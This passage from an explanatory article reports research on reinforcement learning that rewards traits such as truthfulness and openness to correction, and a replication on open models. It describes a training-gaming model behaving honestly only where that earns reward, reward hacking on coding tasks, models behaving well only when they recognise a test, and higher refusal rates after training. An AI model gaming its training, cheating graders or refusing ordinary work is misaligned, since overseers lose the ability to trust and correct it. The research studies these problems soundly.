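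### Rewarding beneficial traits

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes a method that adds reward for intended behaviour. The researchers wrote realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains, including law and engineering, and gave each conversation criteria for a good response. In one conversation, a user asks about a medical study that the model had cited earlier, and a good response admits that the model can't verify the study.

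These conversations made up 5% of the data in one model's reinforcement learning run. A second model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computing power, but only on standard data. The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that were not part of the training. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the decline was significant on 3.

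Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. This model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The gain therefore came from the reward, not from the conversations themselves, so this method changes the loss gap in the log-odds rule.

Even 5% of the data can matter a great deal. In the KL example, suppose gaming still leads by 0.1 on 95% of tasks but earns 1 less than honest work on the other 5%. Its average lead falls to

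0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.045,

and if the model makes one choice for all tasks, its final odds fall from 2.2 to 0.009. But a capable training-gaming model may recognise that honesty earns more in those conversations and be honest there. It would then lose nothing on the 5% and keep an average lead of 0.095, for final odds of 1.3 to 1.

In a further experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues restricted the added conversations to health, and the model still improved on tests in other fields. On coding tasks designed to induce cheating, its score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which still leaves a lot of cheating. This is some evidence that the training did more than teach the model what these particular graders rewarded, because learning only what health graders reward would not obviously reduce cheating at coding.

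The model trained on all 12 domains also refused more often than the baseline, in 23.9% of responses on the alignment evaluations against 13.2%, and in 2.7% of ordinary conversations against 1.5%. Refusals don't explain all the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. They found no loss of capability, and performance on a software engineering benchmark rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. To check whether the model behaved well only when it recognised a test, they tested it on 16 evaluations based on real user data. It improved on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

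The traits also persisted through some further training. The researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, which usually makes them behave worse in other areas too. On three general alignment evaluations, scored from 0 to 1, the scores of a model that had not been through reinforcement learning fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27. The scores of the model trained on beneficial traits fell by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16. However, the comparison doesn't show that training on the traits caused the smaller drops, because ordinary reinforcement learning might also make behaviour harder to change.

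In *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026), Samyani and Jozdien tried to reproduce the results with open models and their own synthetic data, since OpenAI had not published its environments or training data. They succeeded with 100 training steps on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The traits improved in domains left out of training, as did alignment benchmark scores and resistance to prompts asking the model to adopt a harmful persona. Results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

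Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their data may not have been good enough to improve those models, or that newer models have less room for improvement. Log odds could help test the second explanation. A shift of 0.8 nats raises a 40% success rate to 60%, but a 90% rate to only about 95%. If those models started with high scores and their log odds rose as much as GPT-OSS-20B's, the training may have worked equally well on all three.
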